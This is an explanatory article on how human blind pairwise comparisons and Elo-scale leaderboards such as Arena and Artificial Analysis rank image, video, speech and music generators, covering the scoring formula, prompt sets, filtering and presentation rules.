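# Human Pairwise Preference Ratings of Image, Video and Audio Generators

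## Blind comparisons and what an Elo score means

Human pairwise preference ratings measure the quality of AI systems that generate images, video, speech and music. People compare two outputs that two unnamed systems made from the same prompt (the request, usually a line or two of text) and choose the better one. A statistical model turns many thousands of these choices into one score per system, and the scores determine the ranking. The approach suits these systems because a prompt rarely has one right answer. For example, many different pictures could satisfy a request for a watercolour of a harbour.

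Suppose a visitor to Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, asks for a concert poster with the date in large letters. The site sends the prompt to two image models and shows the two posters side by side without the models' names. After the visitor votes for one, the site reveals the names and draws a new pair of models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the public ranking only if the visitor cast it while the models were anonymous, so that a famous name cannot influence the choice.

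In a blind pairwise comparison, a person, called a rater, is given two outputs that unnamed models produced from the same prompt and judges between them. The recorded judgment is called a vote. Sites differ in which votes they allow and whose votes they count. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes a site for images and video with four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, offers no tie in its speech comparisons, according to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Arena accepts votes from any visitor. For images, Artificial Analysis counts only votes from a panel whose members it screens before they see a comparison, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

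A leaderboard pools these votes and lists a rank, score, interval and vote count for each model. Around late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with a score of 1195, an interval of 9 points either way and 13,645 samples (the company's term for votes involving that model). The interval is a 95% confidence interval, a range around the score that reflects the limited number of votes and narrows as more come in. In the text-to-video ranking that Arena (2026) published on May 12, a model from xAI had 108,058 votes and an interval of 7 points either way, while one from Luma AI had 1,121 votes and an interval of 22.

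Both publishers also give a rank range, the best and worst positions a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. Sunburst's range was 1 to 2 because another OpenAI model, GPT Image 2.5 Flare, scored only slightly lower, at 1189.

### Reading the scale

Both sites print their scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only the difference between two scores carries meaning. If D is model A's score minus model B's, then the chance that a rater prefers A's output is

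P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When the scores are equal, D = 0 and A's chance of winning is one half. The formula gives odds of 10^(D/400) in A's favour, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. The number 400 is a convention from chess.

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected win rate | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 1.4 |
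| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 14.0 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 40.9 |

The last column, the preference margin, is how far the win rate is from 50%, in percentage points. Near an even match, every seven Elo points or so add one percentage point to the win rate, so Sunburst's six-point lead over Flare corresponds to a win rate of 50.9%. Each extra point adds less as the lead grows. The first 200 points raise the win rate from 50% to 76%, and the next 200 raise it only to 91%.

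Differences in Elo score add, so the corresponding odds multiply. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C at odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16 to 1. The scale assumes that people's preferences follow this arithmetic at least roughly, though they need not. This assumption lets a publisher rank 165 image models without collecting a large sample of votes for each of the 13,530 possible pairs. It also means that a win rate calculated from two scores is a prediction based on both models' results against the whole pool, and the two may have rarely or never been compared directly. Jiang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each model, so a 60% win rate on their site includes some comparisons that neither model won.

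Companies usually announce gains in Elo points alone, which the table helps translate into expected win rates. On August 10, 2026, in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, Microsoft AI reported that its new image generator had gained 79 points over its predecessor, MAI-Image-2.5, on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. By the formula, raters shown one picture from each model should prefer the newer model's 61.2% of the time. For prompts that call for legible text in the picture, Microsoft AI reported a gain of 91 points, which corresponds to 62.8%. These are real improvements for a single release, but a good deal smaller than the point gains might suggest to someone who doesn't know the formula. The announcement gives no interval for either figure.

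The gap between the same two models is different in other sets of votes. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in September, MAI-Image-2.6 had 1148 points and MAI-Image-2.5 had 1103, a lead of 45 points and an expected win rate of 56.4%. In the Art category of Arena's text-to-image ranking, published on November 29 (Arena, 2026), the lead was 57 points, for an expected win rate of 58.1%. All three sets of votes favour the newer model, but the size of its lead varies with the raters and prompts.

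### Why scores do not travel between leaderboards

Gaps vary from site to site, and scores can't be compared between leaderboards at all. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that adding the same amount to every model's strength changes none of the predictions, so each leaderboard needs a reference point. Artificial Analysis fixes the score of one model, the anchor, at 1000. The anchor is FLUX.2 [dev], a model from November 2025, for images; Zonos-v0.1 on the *Speech Arena Leaderboard*; and MiniMax Music 3.0 on *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the company's ranking for songs. If a speech model and an image model both score 1100, that means only that each should beat its own anchor 64% of the time.

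Playground v2.5, an image generator from early 2024, has had very different scores on different lists. It led the text-to-image ranking of Jiang and colleagues in October 2024 with 1122 points, 8 ahead of FLUX.1 [dev]. On Artificial Analysis' list two years later, it had 776 points and ranked 147th. Its score was lower because the later list sets its 1000 mark at a much newer and stronger model. FLUX.1 [dev] was also 65 points ahead of it on that list. Part of that reversal may be noise, since the 2024 interval for FLUX.1 [dev] ran to more than 40 points either way. Different prompts and raters could account for the rest.

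Ratios of scores have no meaning either, although leaderboards sometimes print them. The image-to-video ranking that Arena (2026) dated December 1 lists MiniMax H3 as the best open model (one whose files anybody can download) at "99% of the frontier score", with 1,495 points against the leader's 1,510. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would change the 99% to 97% without altering any prediction. The gap would still be 15 points, which means that the leader should win 52.2% of the time. In the Art category for images, Arena puts the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the frontier score. That is a gap of roughly 200 points, so the leader should win about three comparisons in four.

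### Comparing instead of marking

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to have people rate each output separately. Telephone and speech engineers have long used the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of a clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). But people use the five steps differently. A generous rater might give clip A a 5 and clip B a 4, while a strict one would give A a 3 and B a 2. Both prefer A, but if the generous rater hears only B and the strict one hears only A, B scores higher, 4 to 3. A large enough crowd, assigned at random, would even this out, but many of the ratings would then go toward cancelling differences between raters.

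In a pairwise comparison, one person judges both outputs together, so differences between people's personal rating scales don't affect the result. Chiang and colleagues say they chose this design for Chatbot Arena because it is hard to hold so many users to one grading rubric, and a user can pick the better of two answers without giving either an absolute score. Taste in images varies at least as much as grading standards do. When Artificial Analysis launched its image arena in 2024, it attributed the difficulty of comparing image models largely to people's differing preferences about how images should look.

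An Elo score depends only on how a model fares against others, so it doesn't measure absolute quality. A vote for the better of two excellent songs is recorded the same way as a vote for the better of two dreadful ones. If every model on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, no score would change. Chatbot Arena and GenAI-Arena have a "both are bad" button that lets raters record their dissatisfaction, but Elo scores don't reflect it. A binary vote also omits the strength of the preference, so a rater who slightly prefers the left-hand image counts the same as one who finds the right-hand image unusable.

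For speech, Artificial Analysis fills part of the gap with a separate pronunciation test. Every model reads the same difficult sentences, which contain items such as 6'2" or an email address, and at least three reviewers judge nearly every clip. They mark yes or no for whether the model pronounced each marked phrase naturally and correctly, and the score is the percentage of yes answers. Unlike an Elo score, this percentage is meaningful without comparing the model to others.

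### From chess tournaments to image arenas

The underlying idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression on people each time they judge it, so the inconsistency of their choices can be used to estimate how far apart two items lie on a common scale. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to estimate the strengths of chess players from tournaments in which not everyone had played everyone else. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently derived the same formula in 1952 for paired-comparison experiments. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two competitors' strengths.

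Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, built the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the international federation in 1970. Online Elo, its update rule, adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. Jiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who play fewer than a hundred games a year. AI models collect thousands of votes of uneven quality, so a method that considers all the votes together gives more stable ratings.

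Chiang and colleagues brought the two traditions to AI chatbots when they opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 language models. The site first published Elo ratings computed one vote at a time, then changed to the Bradley-Terry model, which its founders judged better for statistical estimation. The name Elo stayed in use, and most image, video and audio leaderboards now apply it to Bradley-Terry strengths converted to the Elo scale.

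Similar ratings of image, video and audio generators soon followed. Jiang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo began collecting votes on GenAI-Arena in February 2024 and had more than 9,000 by that autumn, covering 35 open-source models for image generation, image editing and video generation. Artificial Analysis started its image leaderboard the same year with more than 45,000 votes and over 700 images from each model. Others built arenas for synthetic speech and 3D models, and the academic project *Music Arena* proposed one for music in July 2025.

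### The main rankings in late 2026

Arena and Artificial Analysis publish the broadest sets of rankings. Arena has separate boards for generating and editing images and video. Its text-to-video board grew from 420,893 votes on 39 models in May to 983,988 votes on 51 models by December 1 (Arena, 2026). The last full count for its text-to-image board comes from LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026), published in January under the site's earlier name.

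Artificial Analysis covers images, video, speech and music. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* lists six video rankings, with separate rankings for clips with sound and silent clips. One speech ranking has each model use its maker's own voices, and another has all the models imitate the same recorded voices. Music has one ranking for songs and one for instrumental pieces. Visitors can vote in the music arena, but the *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* excludes their votes from the ratings.

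| Ranking | Date of the figures | Models | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, text-to-image, all prompts | January 12, 2026 | 38 | 4,179,342 in total |
| Arena, text-to-image, Art category only | November 29, 2026 | 88 | 953,510 in total |
| Arena, text-to-video | December 1, 2026 | 51 | 983,988 in total |
| Arena, image-to-video | December 1, 2026 | 51 | 2,699,223 in total |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-image | about late September 2026 | 165 | about 1,900 to 21,500 per model |
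| Artificial Analysis, speech, makers' own voices | about early August 2026 | 92 | about 560 to 7,500 per model |
| Artificial Analysis, songs with vocals | about early November 2026 | 13 | about 3,000 to 3,300 per model |

Arena reports total votes, while Artificial Analysis reports the number of votes involving each model. Each vote compares two models, so Artificial Analysis's song counts represent about 20,800 votes. Arena's image-to-video board has about 130 times as many votes, spread over about four times as many models.

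## Where prompts come from and how they shape the ranking

The outcome of a comparison depends partly on the prompt. Nearly every current image generator can draw a red apple on a table, so a rater who sees two such pictures has little reason to prefer one. The pictures can differ much more when the prompt asks for a poster with forty words of small print. Two leaderboards that test the same models with different prompts can therefore rank them differently, even if their raters have the same taste.

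Prompts come mainly from visitors to open arenas, who type whatever they want, and from publishers such as Artificial Analysis, which write a set of prompts in advance and choose what it covers.

### Prompts that visitors type

On Arena, the person who types the prompt usually also votes. For video, this has been the rule only since March 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Before that, members of a Discord server could also vote on clips other people had requested. Someone who wants a logo for a bakery is better placed than a stranger to choose between two logos. But nobody plans the mix of requests, so it reflects the interests of whoever visits the site.

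Arena analysed more than 4 million text-to-image prompts and defined seven categories: photorealistic and cinematic images; product, branding and commercial design; cartoon, anime and fantasy; art; portraits; text rendering; and 3D imaging. Photorealistic and cinematic prompts make up about 43% of the total and 3D prompts about 10%. The categories overlap. A prompt for a cereal box, for example, involves both commercial design and text rendering. The prompts vary widely in detail. One is just "Random sfw" (safe for work, meaning nothing explicit), while another describes a misty street in a Danish village and specifies the camera model, the shutter speed and the mud on a black cat.

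The mix of prompts also changes over time. In September 2025, after a popular Google model nicknamed nano-banana increased image traffic, Arena noticed image requests on a separate board for models that answer questions about pictures and filtered them out. On May 12, 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into blind comparisons, noting that their prompts tend to be longer and harder. On October 26, it added image comparisons from Agent Mode, its setting for AI agents. Changes like these can move a model's score even if the model and voters' tastes stay the same.

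### Prompts written to a plan

Artificial Analysis builds its image prompt set from ten use cases, such as advertising, retail, film, architecture and interface design, and nine capabilities, such as text rendering, layout, lighting, physics and human anatomy. Every prompt has one main tag from each list, and the company samples evenly across the 90 combinations. A prompt for a floor plan might be tagged architecture and layout, and one for a perfume advertisement marketing and materials, because glass and liquid are hard to render. For image editing, the company keeps the ten use cases but replaces the capabilities with seven kinds of edit, such as restyling a scene or changing the words on a sign. Each editing instruction comes with its own source picture.

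People curate all the image prompts, which are in English, and draw on anonymised prompts from real users. They write in plain sentences and avoid phrasing that suits one family of models. For example, some older generators respond best to strings of keywords, so keyword prompts would favour them.

For video, Artificial Analysis combines ten use cases with ten capabilities, including camera control, lip sync and consistency across shots. The text-to-video ranking for clips with sound uses 1,000 prompts, or about ten per combination, and the silent one uses 500. The company considers the leading models good at simple requests, so to separate them it sets a "high complexity floor" for each capability, with large movements instead of subtle ones and several subjects that interact. It also tags each prompt with a visual style but doesn't balance the styles, and most prompts are photorealistic.

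Model developers write prompt sets as well. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen-Image models, runs a site called AI Arena. Its staff curated about 5,000 prompts that vary in subject, style and photographic perspective, and invited more than 200 evaluators from various professions to judge the results, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another format that developers increasingly use in their technical reports. Professional raters compare two models on a fixed set of typically 100 to 1,000 prompts, and each model gets one attempt per prompt, so its developer can't pick the best of several. These studies can score qualities such as instruction following and visual consistency separately, but developers usually run them on their own models, which creates a risk of bias.

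### How easy prompts pull scores together

Suppose raters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time on prompts that bring out a difference between them. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 147 points. Now suppose that 15% of all votes concern prompts on which the two outputs are equally good, or on which no image could be right, so that raters in effect toss a coin. Model A wins 70% of the other votes and half of the coin flips:

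0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.67

A win rate of 67% corresponds to a lead of 123 points, so the coin flips have lowered A's measured lead by 24 points even though A is as good as before.

More generally, if a share c of the votes are coin flips and the true win rate is p, the leaderboard records a win rate of

p′ = (1 − c) × p + c × 0.5

The preference margin shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size, so in the example it falls from 20 percentage points to 17. Measured in Elo points, the loss is proportionally larger for big leads than for small ones:

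| True lead | True win rate | Win rate with 15% coin flips | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 56.1% | 42 |
| 147 | 70.0% | 67.0% | 123 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 84.8% | 298 |

A model that won every meaningful comparison would still get only 92.5% of all votes, which caps its lead at 436 points.

A small study that Alibaba ran on its own image generator, described in the technical report *Z-Image* (2025), gives some idea of how common such comparisons are. Three annotators compared Z-Image with FLUX.2 [dev] on each of 222 samples, using prompts in the style of ordinary users. They preferred Z-Image in 46.4% of cases and FLUX.2 [dev] in 12.6%, and rated the two pictures as the same in the other 41.0%. Z-Image won 79% of the cases with a preference, which would be a lead of 226 points. If the annotators had had no "same" option and had guessed instead, Z-Image would have won 67% of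 all cases, a lead of 122 points.

Other data show fewer ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that 14.2% of comparisons were near-ties in Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of human choices between generated images. The study also found wider margins on curated prompts.

### Arena's filter for noisy prompts

Many prompts on Arena's text-to-image site could not lead to a meaningful comparison. Arena found that some visitors tried to edit a picture without uploading one, some wanted a video, and others didn't ask for an image at all. One person wanted a one-page résumé in plain text to paste into Word. Another described a slow zoom and a camera pan across a party. A third submitted a joke about a "stable" coin with an unstable price, then asked about other people's worst currency stories.

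In February 2026 Arena introduced a filter that uses a language model to identify noisy prompts, and recalculated the ranking without them. The filter removed about 15% of prompts. Strong models gained points and weak models lost points, as expected when near-random votes are removed. Arena gave a similar explanation, saying that votes on noisy prompts had lowered the best models' scores and raised the weakest models' scores. The share of unusable material was similar on GenAI-Arena, where experts reviewed a sample of votes and Jiang and colleagues counted 86.57% as valid after setting aside items with explicit content or technical faults.

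Any rule that drops prompts on which models do about equally well will widen the spread of scores, so the wider spread alone is not enough to establish Arena's claim that the filtered ranking is more stable and reliable. Excluding short, simple requests would also widen the spread, but the ranking would then miss a good part of what people use image generators for.

No picture could satisfy the résumé request, so the votes on it contain no information about image quality and can be dropped without harming the ranking. The party prompt is less clear, because a still of the party can be better or worse, and a visitor who came to the wrong page might have a real preference between two stills. The joke is also less clear, since a model that turned it into a good cartoon would have made sensible use of a vague prompt, and many people write vague prompts.

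Arena could settle much of this by publishing the results on the removed prompts alone. If the models that lead overall won about half of their comparisons on those prompts, the votes were noise. If they won 55% or 60%, the filter removed weak but real evidence. If lower-ranked models won, the filter changed what the ranking measures. Arena's announcement shows how the scores shifted but not these results.

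If the removed votes were pure noise, removing them increases the gaps between closely matched models by about 18% (1 divided by 0.85), but having fewer votes widens the confidence intervals by about 8%. The net benefit is modest. The ranking separates models about as well as it would have with 18% more votes and no filter.

### Retiring prompts

Artificial Analysis tests its own image prompts every month. It flags a prompt for retirement if, across the votes on that prompt, the model with the higher overall score wins at a rate statistically indistinguishable from 50%. It also compares its set with recent prompts from real users and drops prompts that no longer resemble them.

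A retired prompt collects no further votes. In the video editing ranking, Artificial Analysis also discards the votes a retired prompt has already received. The latest version of that ranking dropped 17 of its 145 prompts. Eight no longer separated the models. The other nine involved extending a scene, which the company decided was adding footage rather than editing it.

The win-rate test flags prompts that every model now handles, but it can also flag prompts on which raters have firm preferences. For example, if the models that are good at woodcuts are scattered evenly through the ranking, the favourite wins about half of the time on a request for a woodcut, and the company flags the prompt even if no rater ever hesitated. (A prompt on which the favourite wins only 30% of the time would stay, because 30% is clearly different from chance.) The remaining prompts agree with the overall ranking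 better than the original set did, but this is somewhat circular, since the company uses the ranking to choose the prompts that then produce the ranking. The test can also flag a prompt because it has too few votes. With 50 votes, a favourite whose true win rate is 60% would look no better than chance most of the time.

Monthly changes make it harder for a developer to tune a model to particular prompts. A developer could still concentrate its training on the use cases and capabilities, which are public and stayed the same from the benchmark's previous version to the current one, so Artificial Analysis's claim that a rotating set "cannot be overfit" seems too strong. Users might well benefit from such training, though.

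### How rank changes with the category

Arena's category rankings show the effect of prompts most clearly, because the site and the voting method stay the same and only the prompts differ. Arena compared seven models using its rankings of January 28, 2026. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 was generally first overall, but Google's Nano Banana Pro did better on 3D prompts. FLUX.2 [dev] was strong in commercial design, art and text rendering, but weaker than its peers in portraits.

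Gains between versions of a model also depend on the category. Microsoft AI, for example, reported a larger gain for MAI-Image-2.6 in text rendering than overall. Still, a large improvement usually shows up in every category. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-2.0 gained points in all eight sub-categories of a text-to-image arena after an extra stage of training on feedback about its outputs. In image editing, it gained 93 points, from 1256 to 1349.

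Ranks can exaggerate these differences. Models in the middle of a long list are often only a few points apart, so a jump of seven places may come from a small change in win rate. Category rankings are also based on fewer votes than the overall ranking.

Scores from two categories are as hard to compare as scores from two leaderboards. Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000 in every category of its image editing rankings. A model with 1150 points for text edits and 1100 for object edits has a larger lead over FLUX.2 [dev] on text edits, but it isn't necessarily better at them, because FLUX.2 [dev] may just be bad at text edits.

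### One model on two arenas

Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image, appeared on two human-preference rankings at about the same time in late 2025. *Z-Image* gives both results:

| | Artificial Analysis | Alibaba AI Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8th | 4th of 9 |
| Score | 1,161 | 1,025 |
| Rank among open models | 1st | 1st |

Alibaba's prompts may suit Alibaba's model, but these figures can't show it, because the two lists also had different models on them. The Artificial Analysis list included Google's Nano Banana Pro, FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage 3.0, and Alibaba's included none of them. Each model added to a list moves every weaker model down one place.

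When Alibaba's arena opened in August 2025, Qwen-Image ranked third of six models, 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra. By the time of the Z-Image report it had fallen to sixth of nine, entirely because three new models had entered above it.

Scores from the two sites can't be compared directly because each site has its own reference point. Z-Image-Turbo's fourth place on Alibaba's arena is also uncertain. The leader was only 23 points ahead, for an expected win rate of 53% against Z-Image-Turbo, and the intervals were about ±16 points. Z-Image-Turbo ranked first among open models on both sites, but Alibaba's list had only two open models, both its own. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require running the same models on both prompt sets with the same raters.

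### Who sets the weights

An overall score weights each kind of prompt by its share of all prompts, so the mix of prompts can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B on photorealistic prompts, and B wins 60% on everything else. If 43% of prompts are photorealistic, as on Arena, B wins 51.4% overall and leads by about 10 points. If the share were 60%, A would win 52% and lead by about 14.

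On Arena, the weight of each kind of prompt depends on what visitors type and which prompts the company filters out. Artificial Analysis gives every use case and every capability equal weight, so architecture and real estate counts as much as advertising. In its video ranking, architecture prompts with lip-synced dialogue count as much as social media prompts with lip-synced dialogue, although people presumably make many more videos of the second kind. Equal weights also depend on how the list is divided. If Artificial Analysis split retail into clothing and other products, retail images would count twice as much.

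The mix of prompt languages also affects the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses only English prompts for images. On LongText-Bench, an automatic test of how accurately models render long passages of text, GPT Image 1 had the best English score of 13 models (0.956) but came sixth in Chinese (0.619), according to *Z-Image*. The test measures accuracy, not preference, but raters who can read Chinese would surely notice the errors. Wu and colleagues note that there is no widely adopted way to weight the two languages in a single score.

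They also list the prompt mix as a basic limitation of arenas. Visitors' requests may not cover all abilities evenly, so a model can rank highly overall and still fail at text rendering or spatial reasoning. Category rankings partly address this problem for the categories that a publisher defines.

Sets of hard prompts may leave out ordinary use, because people choose them for how well they separate models. In November 2025, Arena launched a chatbot ranking based only on expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of its users' prompts. Arena said it chose these questions because they produce "sharper separations between models". Users may see little of that separation on the other 94.5% of prompts.

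Suppose A beats B 70% of the time on hard prompts, but both models handle 60% of a particular user's prompts equally well. By the dilution formula, A wins 58% of the time on that user's prompts, and its rating lead falls from 147 points to 56. If A costs several times as much per picture, B may be the better choice for that user.

There are still good arguments for hard prompts. Someone choosing between the best models probably has demanding work in mind, and one unusable picture for an important job can matter more than a slight preference on a hundred easy ones. Difficult requests also tend to become routine as models improve. Artificial Analysis has a use case called Frontier, for tasks at or beyond the limit of current models. Artificial Analysis also checks its prompts against recent user prompts, which should keep the set from drifting too far from real requests. But that check can't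 keep a common request in the set once every model handles it well, because the prompt will fail the win-rate test.

Publishers could reduce the problem by offering raters a "same" button and reporting how often raters press it on a sample of everyday prompts. Annotators saw no clear difference between Z-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] in 41% of cases. For someone who wants ordinary pictures, that figure is probably more useful than a 226-point lead in the remaining cases.

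## Generating, pairing and showing the outputs

Once it has a prompt, a site has to run the models, choose which two to compare and show their outputs to a voter. Each step can favour a model for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as a louder soundtrack or a lucky first attempt. Publishers set rules to prevent most of these biases, and the rules differ from site to site.

### Generating the outputs

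Image, video and music generators start from random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different result on every run. On Arena, each visitor's request makes two models produce new outputs, so an unlucky run affects only one vote. Artificial Analysis generates one image per prompt from each model and reuses it whenever that prompt comes up. If a model draws a pianist with six fingers, that image appears in all of the model's comparisons on that prompt. Such accidents mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

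*Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), which proposes a new method for generating video, also allowed one attempt per prompt for its human ratings, always using the first clip generated with a fixed seed. The seed is the number that determines the random starting point. Artificial Analysis uses 42 wherever a model lets users set it. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't give two different models equivalent starting points, since each turns the same number into something different.

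Some researchers show raters several outputs from each model at once. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) describes a study with 99 prompts in which raters saw two rows of three clips, one row per model, and chose the row they would rather watch. With three clips, raters can notice when a model returns nearly the same scene every time, and their instructions listed diversity among the things to consider. Most leaderboards show only one output per prompt, so they don't penalize a model that always returns a similar, safe result.

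For the remaining image settings, such as the number of refinement steps, Artificial Analysis uses each developer's published defaults. Every picture is 1024 by 1024 pixels. If a model's smallest format is larger, the company shrinks the result, so a model gains little from being able to draw fine detail at larger sizes. For video, Artificial Analysis asks for ten seconds of widescreen 1080p at 24 frames per second and uses the closest values the model supports, rounding up when two are equally close.

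A model's outputs can also depend on which company runs it. In September 2025 Arena listed Seedream 4 from its maker, ByteDance, separately from two versions on the hosting service fal.ai, because of differences in hosting. Artificial Analysis keeps one entry per model, but when a model moves to a new host in its arena, it stops counting votes on the model's earlier outputs.

Many services also rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the model. A request for "a cat on a boat" might become a paragraph about golden light and a slow camera move. The result often looks richer but may contain things the user didn't ask for. For video, Artificial Analysis turns this feature on only when the model's creator recommends it. Some scores therefore measure a generator together with its rewriter, which is reasonable for customers who will use both but less informative about the generator alone.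 Arena has sometimes listed such combinations separately, as with Qwen-3-Image-Prompt-Extend in August 2025.

Researchers can also rank the systems that rewrite prompts. For *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), 60 trained experts compared rewritten prompts, and the videos made from them, without knowing which system had rewritten the prompt. One of the 11 entries in the text-to-video pool was the user's original prompt, so the researchers could check whether rewriting helped at all.

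### Refusals and failures

A blind comparison needs two outputs, so a model that produces nothing usually isn't given a loss. In its video editing rankings, Artificial Analysis found that some models decline edits to speech or source clips with real people or copyrighted material. It scores these models on the prompts they completed and adds a note.

Suppose a model wins 60% of the comparisons it takes part in, which puts it 70 points ahead of its rival, but fails to produce an output for one prompt in five. If each failure counted as a loss, it would win only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.60) and be 14 points behind. Refusing hard prompts doesn't automatically raise a model's score, because its opponents face the same prompts in the remaining comparisons. But it does help a model to refuse the prompts on which it would have done worst against those opponents.

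*VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make videos by writing code, shows how much a ranking can depend on whether missing videos are counted. Human raters compared only videos that played properly. Their ranking of nine systems almost matched the ranking based on the benchmark's own judge scores for delivered videos, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means that two rankings agree perfectly). When the researchers scored a missing video as zero, the correlation fell to 0.77. One system, Argon, dropped from fourth to seventh, and another, Sol, rose from ninth to sixth because it was more likely to produce a video, though its videos were less attractive.

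Artificial Analysis treats a clip that is too short less harshly than a missing one. It shows raters the longest clip the model can make beside a rival's ten-second clip, and they decide whether to count the shorter length against the model.

### Choosing which models meet

The simplest method is to draw two models at random with equal chances. *Music Arena* started this way, choosing among the models able to handle each request, and its designers list the method as something to improve. Equal chances produce many lopsided comparisons. A model that is 400 points ahead should win ten times out of eleven, so one more win adds little information.

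In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a vote gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083 for a 400-point gap, so a vote on the even match gives about three times as much information.

*K-Sort Arena* (2025) describes an arena for image and video generators that favours groupings of models expected to give the most useful results, as well as groupings it has rarely tried. The paper measures regret, the shortfall from always picking the best grouping. Regret grows in proportion to the number of comparisons under random selection, but only with the logarithm of that number under the arena's rule, so the ranking settles with fewer votes.

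Artificial Analysis draws opponents evenly in some of its image studies and favours models with similar scores in others. It also gives new models extra comparisons for a while. Pairing close rivals is efficient, but if models were compared only with their neighbours in the ranking, the gap between first and fiftieth place would be a sum of many small gaps, and any departures from the Elo formula could accumulate. Close rivals are also harder to tell apart, so raters may guess more. For speech, Artificial Analysis limits the share of a model's comparisons that can be against any one opponent.

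Arena also includes unreleased models, which developers test there under anonymous labels. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Up to 80% of battles could therefore involve an unreleased model. Because Arena never pairs two unreleased models, their relative strength has to be inferred from their results against public ones. Arena samples public models roughly equally, except that it draws new and leading ones more often. This gives visitors better outputs, and Arena corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates scores.

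Publishers generally randomise which output goes on the left, so that raters who favour one side don't consistently help one model.

### Showing pictures and clips

Two still images fit on one screen, so a rater can look back and forth between the same detail in each. Artificial Analysis allows a vote only after the rater has spent a minimum time with each image. Video is harder to compare because nobody can closely watch two moving scenes at once. Artificial Analysis plays both clips at full size in a single player and lets the rater switch between them. In the study that showed clips in rows, all six played together in a silent loop, and raters were asked to watch one full playback before voting. Simultaneous playback makes differences in overall motion easy to see, but a rater could easily miss a brief flaw in one clip, such as a hand that distorts for half a second.

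Artificial Analysis accepts a vote once each video has played for at least eight seconds, which is most of a standard clip. It shrinks videos above 1080p but never enlarges low-resolution ones, which puts models limited to 720p at a disadvantage. For image-to-video comparisons, the rater also sees the starting picture and can check whether a face has changed.

People tend to prefer the louder of two similar recordings, so Artificial Analysis adjusts each soundtrack toward −18 LUFS (a standard unit of perceived loudness). It raises or lowers the whole track by a single amount, which preserves the differences in volume within the track and any flaws in the mix. The company also asks raters to wear headphones for these clips.

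Artificial Analysis ranks silent clips separately from clips with sound. If it ranked them together, a video of breaking glass with a convincing crash could beat a better-looking silent one, and votes would mostly depend on which model had a soundtrack. On Arena, some generations have sound and others don't because not all models support it. Its video scores therefore reflect both picture quality and the presence of sound, and the weight of each depends on how many visitors have their speakers on.

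Arena's video clips typically run five to eight seconds, and visitors must view both clips in a pair before voting. As of March 2026, visitors had to log in, could make two requests a day and might wait up to ten minutes for the result. Visitors who wait that long probably watch the clips with some care.

### Listening to speech and music

Listeners can't judge two voices speaking at once, so they have to compare the second clip with their memory of the first. Replaying the clips helps, but many people won't bother. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* requires visitors to play at least three seconds of each clip and recommends a quiet room and good headphones. A visitor could therefore vote before hearing the model stumble over a phone number at the end. Deccan AI, which runs the VoxClash speech ranking, requires raters to play both clips in full.

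The choice of voice may matter as much as the model. If one system reads in a warm female voice and the other in a flat male one, the vote may have little to do with pronunciation or pacing. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that uses developers' own voices, both clips in a pair have the same gender and accent. The company selects up to eight voices per model, two for each combination of male or female and US or UK accent. It favours neutral voices that feature prominently in the developer's products. Developers with many voices can request particular ones, which lets them choose their best.

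The company's other speech ranking gives all the models the same recordings to imitate, which for English are eight professional voices. This removes the advantage of having hired a pleasant speaker, but it makes the score depend partly on skill at imitation, and a model with excellent voices of its own may imitate other voices badly. Some models accept only a short sample, so the company cuts the recording for them, typically to between 5 and 15 seconds.

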